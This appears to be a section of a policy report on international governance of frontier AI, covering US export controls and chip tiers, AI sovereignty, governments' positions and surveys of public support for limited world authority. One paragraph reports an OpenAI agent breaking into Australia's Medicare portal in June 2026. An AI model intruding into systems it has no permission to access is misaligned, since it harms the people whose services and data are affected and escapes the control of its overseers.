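The United States has more power over frontier AI than the Commission and shares none of it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. A presidential order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

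A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of Anthropic's models would have lost access to it for 19 days, and its government had no vote on the decision. On Pettit's account, countries that depend on American models were already dominated before June, because Washington could have cut off their access at any time.

American controls on chips reach even further. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how they grew. The Biden administration began by restricting China's access to a narrow range of advanced chips, a policy it called "small yard, high fence". Smugglers and middlemen found ways to evade the controls. Within about two years, the administration had written a rule covering large data centres, advanced chips and the most capable models in every country.

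That rule sorted countries into three groups (Frazier 2025, *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*). Eighteen countries, including Britain, France and Germany, could buy American chips more or less freely. Most of the world faced a cap on the number of chips, and about 25 adversaries could import almost none. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

This is a clear example of scope expansion in AI policy, and one government did it without a treaty. It should worry people who hope that a collective body would control only a few chips, since that body would face the same smugglers. But it also weakens the case for refusing a treaty to stay free of outside control, because most countries had no vote on the tiers.

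Frazier distinguishes between strong and weak AI sovereignty. A country with strong sovereignty gets all its data, chips, talent and energy at home, while one with weak sovereignty gets some of them from trusted allies. Many governments have accepted weak sovereignty, usually by relying on Nvidia's chips or China's free models. France, for example, can support a domestic AI company, Mistral, and still need American chips.

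Legal sovereignty also does little to keep out other countries' AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia had every legal right to regulate AI on its territory but still didn't know what had happened to its health system.

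The table sets out roughly what different states can do now, and what they would lose if a treaty capped frontier training.

| State | Power over frontier AI now | What a cap would cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Build it, restrict its release, withhold chips | Its lead, and its freedom to decide alone |
| China | Build models close to the frontier and give them away | The chance to catch up or overtake |
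| EU members | Together, fine companies or exclude their models | Little they use now, except possibly for France |
| Kenya | Restrict models at home | A right to build that it can't afford to use |

For Kenya, the legal right to train a frontier model is worth something only if training becomes much cheaper or Kenya can trade the right for access. A seat on a body that decided when to cut off access could be worth more, but it would be worth very little if the United States and China held all the votes.

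### What governments have asked for

The United States has been the most direct in opposing international governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

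On 29 September 2026, Trump met about twenty executives and investors at the White House, where company leaders signed a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen reports that the commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire an outside auditor, whose reports would go to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports.

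Trump's tone varied that autumn. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The United States has refused a body that could overrule it, but it still belongs to an international network that, as Christoph notes, develops shared methods for testing advanced AI.

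In 1946 the United States offered to pool its atomic monopoly, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States now has the strongest AI, and it is the one refusing to pool control. This makes a limited treaty harder to start, because American allies have less to offer the United States than it had to offer them in 1946.

In its official statements, China is more supportive of international institutions and just as protective of sovereignty. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and supports discussing an international institution within the UN. It also objects to exclusive groups and to cutting off supplies, a complaint about American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World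 AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

Sovereign equality fits some designs for an international AI agreement much better than others. It is hard to reconcile with MIRI's draft, even though China would be one of the two governments in charge. China could also cite it as a respectable reason to refuse inspectors. Cooperation on training and access would require little of China, and neither of these proposals commits it to opening its laboratories.

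Other leaders went further in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States, China or Britain. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

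Such an institution would be narrow. It would cover frontier models, and its strongest power would be to call a meeting where states would decide whether to stop anything. That protects their sovereignty well, but it leaves the hardest decision until after the dangerous capability exists.

In November a smaller group met in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of test results. The declaration transfers no authority, and the companies' compliance would remain "under the oversight" of national authorities. Common tests would help a later treaty, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on capability if everyone measures it differently.

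Britain plans to seek a compact on AI at the G20 summit in 2027. Unlike the Finnish and Paris texts, the G20 includes both the United States and China. It works by consensus and can't bind its members, so a compact there would probably be a political promise. Most African countries would take part only through the African Union.

Many governments outside these groups fear a division like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. India has never joined the treaty, partly for this reason. A cap on frontier training could have a similar effect if the leading countries kept their best models and everyone else had to stop. The signatories of the Finnish text seem aware of this, since they want stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits.

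Görgen argues that governments of the Global South are being left out while American companies and the White House write the rules. That is true of the White House lunch but less true of the September call, whose signatories included South Africa and Kazakhstan. Both countries gave up nuclear weapons on their soil in the 1990s, so they have some experience of accepting a limit that others escaped. Görgen's objection seems to me a good reason to guarantee access and votes for countries outside the frontier, but not to prefer the present arrangement, which already divides them from the leaders and promises them nothing.

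### Putting domestic rules first

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, argues that the United States should concentrate on governing AI at home. Ball accepts that AI may one day be so capable that it needs a global system, but sees "currently no path to achieving it" because international institutions are weakening and the two leading AI countries are rivals.

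Ball also objects on principle that each country has the right to choose how to use AI, within very wide bounds that should be set only by catastrophic or existential harm. This view is close to bounded sovereignty, but he doubts whether anyone could police those bounds without surveillance of every use of AI in the world.

Ball instead proposes private governance, in which a government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and inspect AI companies. A company could choose to join one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it when a customer misused its AI to cause harm, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke a body's licence for ignoring violations, and competition among the bodies would discourage needless rules. Ball thinks such bodies could work across borders more easily than governments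 can. If a treaty became possible, the United States could offer rules it had already tested.

Eight contact points and a 36-person evaluation unit in Europe suggest that governments have a lot to learn before they could staff a global inspectorate. Belfield's plan for an international agency begins with national regulators.

The worry about surveillance, like Thiel's warning about keystrokes, applies better to controls on use than to controls on training. Ball agrees that governments can see chips much more easily than software. He adds that controls encourage rivals to build their own chips, which will make a limit on training harder to enforce.

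But Ball himself estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. This is a reason to hurry, because a treaty that is feasible now might not be after three years of domestic experiments.

Private certification also can't reach everyone who matters. Protection from American lawsuits gives a Chinese laboratory little reason to seek certification, and gives an army none. Even an American company can't lose more than it owns in a lawsuit, so the threat of one gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Domestic rules may also undervalue harm to foreigners, who don't vote. This is the spillover problem that made frontier AI a candidate for pooling.

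The White House commitment is a weaker arrangement than Ball's, so it would be unfair to judge his proposal by it. His private bodies would need independence from industry and a government licence that they could lose, and a company's board has neither. Still, the commitment shows what "domestic first" can become when a government likes the companies' promises and doesn't insist on independent, licensed bodies.

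McBride and Thierer go further than Ball and reject binding limits on American AI outright. They argue that agreements will never bind illiberal states, that rivals would use any pause to catch up, and that checking compliance would require access to models and data that nobody would grant. They also ask who would decide what "safe" and "fair" mean, and warn that a limit on AI could become a limit on speech.

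The last point supports a short list of reserved matters. A treaty that promised "aligned" AI would have to define fairness, but one with a published compute limit would not. The claim about illiberal states is too strong, because the Soviet Union kept to some arms control agreements when it could see that the Americans were keeping to them too. Whether China would do the same depends on verification, and the tools for checking training without revealing secrets to inspectors are still unfinished.

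### Whether anyone has offered to give up authority

No government appears to have publicly offered to cede authority over training frontier AI. The EU's members have come closest by giving the Commission sole supervision of models on their market, but each kept the right to build any AI it wants for its own military. The September call asks states to explore creating an institution, and the Paris declaration leaves oversight to national governments. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, responded to the UN speeches by asking every country to license AI companies itself and halt the most dangerous work.

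The lack of an offer doesn't prove that states would refuse a good one. The countries that signed the September call mostly can't build frontier AI, so they would give up little by making a conditional offer. They might promise to open their large data centres to inspectors and respect a common training limit as soon as the United States and China did the same. That would give both countries a specific text to accept or reject, though it wouldn't restrain either of them.

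## What surveys show about support for limited world authority

Governments would find it easier to give some authority to an international body if their voters approved. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public about putting only frontier AI under international control. The closest evidence is a large experiment on world government in general. Polls about AI provide some further evidence, though few specify who would enforce the rules.

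### World government with and without limits

For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people online in 17 countries that together hold 54% of the world's population. They surveyed Britain in 2018, and Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019. They surveyed Australia, Canada, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey in 2021.

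Each person answered one randomly assigned version of a question about how far they supported or opposed a world government. One version gave no further description of the government. Another described it as democratic, with people worldwide represented "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". Another gave it authority over "global issues like" climate change, poverty and peace, while "national governments would maintain control over issues that are not global". A combined version included both descriptions.

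| Description of the world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited | 69% | 72% |

Because the versions were assigned at random, the groups should have been alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from small random differences. The wording therefore caused the extra support for the limited version, which was 18 percentage points when each country counts equally.

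The experiment can't show which part of the wording had this effect. The limited version promised that national governments would keep control of other matters, but it also named three popular causes for the world government to pursue. Someone who wants to end poverty may have supported this version for that cause and ignored the limit. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the causes the same and vary only the promise.

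Adding the limit to a government already described as democratic raised support by only two points. Perhaps either description is enough to calm the fear of a world tyranny. If so, voters may see a short list of powers and fair voting as partly interchangeable, although they protect states against different things.

Many respondents also had mild opinions. About 43% of those who read the limited version chose "somewhat support" or "somewhat oppose" on a scale with no neutral option.

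This world government would have far broader authority than an AI body. Peace, poverty and climate change together cover more than Clark and Sohn proposed to put under shared control in 1958, and the phrase "global issues like" allows for other issues too. Respondents weren't told who would decide which issues were global.

### Where majorities were missing

Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries surveyed opposed a world government when it was described without details. When it was described as democratic and limited, majorities supported it in every country except the United States. Support was between 75% and 82% in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, but only 58% in Argentina and 56% in Russia. In China it was 71%, though more than half of supporters chose only "somewhat support".

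In the United States, 55% opposed even the full version, and 70% opposed a world government described without details. About 31% of the American sample gave no answer, far more than in most other countries. That left roughly 180 answers to each version, so sampling error alone is about seven points either way. Americans were clearly less supportive than most people elsewhere, but they could have been evenly split on the full version.

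The words "world government" may account for part of the American resistance. Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" with power to make binding decisions on global challenges.

People in more powerful countries tended to be less supportive. The gap between more and less powerful countries seemed to depend more on the body's authority over global issues than on whether it would be democratic. The researchers suggest that worries about sovereignty may help explain this. Power, wealth and political freedom tend to go together, so 17 countries are too few to show which of the three matters most.

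### International rules for AI

A more recent experiment found the same reluctance in the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

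Proposals that put safety first were 12 points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. International proposals were only about three points more likely to win than national ones. People in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

International rules had a modest advantage in support for the workplace and policing and a larger one for warfare. This roughly fits the theory of spillovers, since one country's military AI threatens others more than its hiring software does. People make some distinction by subject, which is encouraging for bounded sovereignty. But none of the proposals concerned the training of frontier models, and an "international level" of regulation could mean anything from shared guidelines to foreign inspectors.

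Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed more strongly preferred international AI rules. Some of the support for such rules therefore probably comes from a general attitude to cooperation rather than a judgement about AI.

People who fear AI may still want their own country to have it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use. They may think their own side needs the technology because it is dangerous. If so, a campaign stressing AI's dangers could increase support for an arms race as well as for a treaty.

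British polls show more support for international control, though the questions came from a campaign group. ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a YouGov poll on 18–19 October 2023. Its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 78% supported a global watchdog for AI and 8% opposed it, while 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) reports that a later YouGov poll of 2,344 adults also found 60% in favour of banning such systems. The watchdog was more popular than the treaty, perhaps because almost any kind of supervision could count as a watchdog.

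### Who should hold the power

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten American voters preferred careful AI development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. They agreed much less on who should regulate AI.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey from March and April 2025 that asked 2,000 American adults who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships.

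The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That answer could also mean distrust of every option, which would be a worse sign for a joint international project. Still, people who thought it more important to monitor advanced AI were more likely to choose the multinational partnership. Many Americans also wanted American leadership in AI, which 72% rated at six or higher on a ten-point scale, and a treaty might force them to choose between that and something else they wanted.

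### What happens when a question mentions a cost

People often support a proposal until they hear about its downsides. The survey questions below differ in too many ways to isolate that effect, but most of them include little information about the downsides.

| Proposal | Place and date | Cost or loss mentioned | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI watchdog | Britain, October 2023 | None reported | 78% |
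| Independent safety standards for AI companies | United States, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% |
| Treaty and agency to ban autonomous weapons | United States, July–August 2025 | Enemies might gain an advantage | 74% |
| Democratic world government for global issues | United States, 2019 | National control over global issues | 45% |

The 86% comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its question included the words "even if it slows down AI development", but a slowdown is hardly a drawback to most respondents. In the same poll of 1,202 adults, 77% said American companies should slow down or stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

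That figure also depends heavily on wording. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares it with a CBS News poll of 2,051 adults taken a week earlier. CBS asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research, without mentioning safety evaluation, and only 55% chose slowing down or stopping. The 22-point gap is larger than the effect of limiting a world government in Ghassim and Pauli's experiment. Different pollsters and samples may account for some of the gap.

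Support also depends on which answers a poll offers. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But when the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to compare different approaches on 10–11 June 2026, most preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Both results can be accurate, since someone may support a ban when it is the only proposal but prefer licensing when that is also an option.

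The most demanding American test of support concerned a treaty to ban weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read a briefing and arguments on both sides. One opposing argument was that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies who used the weapons anyway. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74% still wanted the United States to work towards a treaty and an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers.

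This is the best evidence that Americans might accept an international body with authority over one dangerous use of AI. But banning a weapon most people find frightening is easier to support than limiting models they use at work. Support had also fallen from 81% in March 2024.

In the same survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many people worried about giving regulators too much power but still wanted regulation. The questionnaire included the argument that government testing of AI would let federal officials insert their own political bias. Of those surveyed, 69% found this argument convincing, but 79% supported the tests. Support might be lower if foreign officials ran them.

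Reminding people of competition with China had a clearer effect. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, the share of Americans who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered the prospect of China taking the lead, though half still preferred limits. Opponents of an AI treaty would surely raise that prospect often.

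None of these questions mentions foreign inspectors in a country's data centres, or a vote that the respondent's own country could lose. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a survey of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, found that most people want nations to work together even if it means compromising on some national interests. This is a useful sign of general goodwill, but respondents could take "some national interests" to mean ones they wouldn't mind compromising on.

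### From an answer to a treaty

In a campaign over an AI treaty, voters would spend months hearing what their country stood to lose. In late 2004, polls showed a clear majority of French voters in favour of the proposed EU constitution, but after a long campaign, 55% voted against it in May 2005. An AI treaty might do better, particularly after an accident, but an early lead in the polls would be a poor guide to the result.

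Surveys also can't show whether people believe a limit would hold. Ghassim and Pauli told respondents that national governments "would maintain control" of other issues, so anyone who took the question at face value was judging a body assumed to keep its promise. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, only 4% of Americans had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply.

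Nobody knows yet whether voters care about the safeguards that matter most in theory, but researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could describe an international body for frontier AI, randomly vary whether it could change its own mandate, whether members could leave, and who had a veto, and then ask people how likely it was to stay within its limits. With about 1,600 people for each version, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five points.

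Even sincere and lasting support may not move governments. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (Fabre et al., 2025) examines whether people in the United States and four Western European countries exaggerate their support for a global climate scheme that would cost rich countries money. It uses a list experiment, in which people say only how many items on a list they support, so nobody has to reveal a view on the scheme itself. There was no sign of exaggeration, and six in ten people preferred a political programme that included the scheme. Yet politicians in rich countries rarely propose international redistribution of this kind.

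The American government likewise opposed the weapons treaty that 74% of Americans supported, and it has rejected calls to slow AI down. Elections may put more pressure on it. Hendrix cites a *Washington Post* report that Democrats attacked the administration's resistance to AI regulation in the 2026 midterm campaign. This pressure may lead to stricter domestic rules, but voters who want those rules don't necessarily support letting an international body enforce them.
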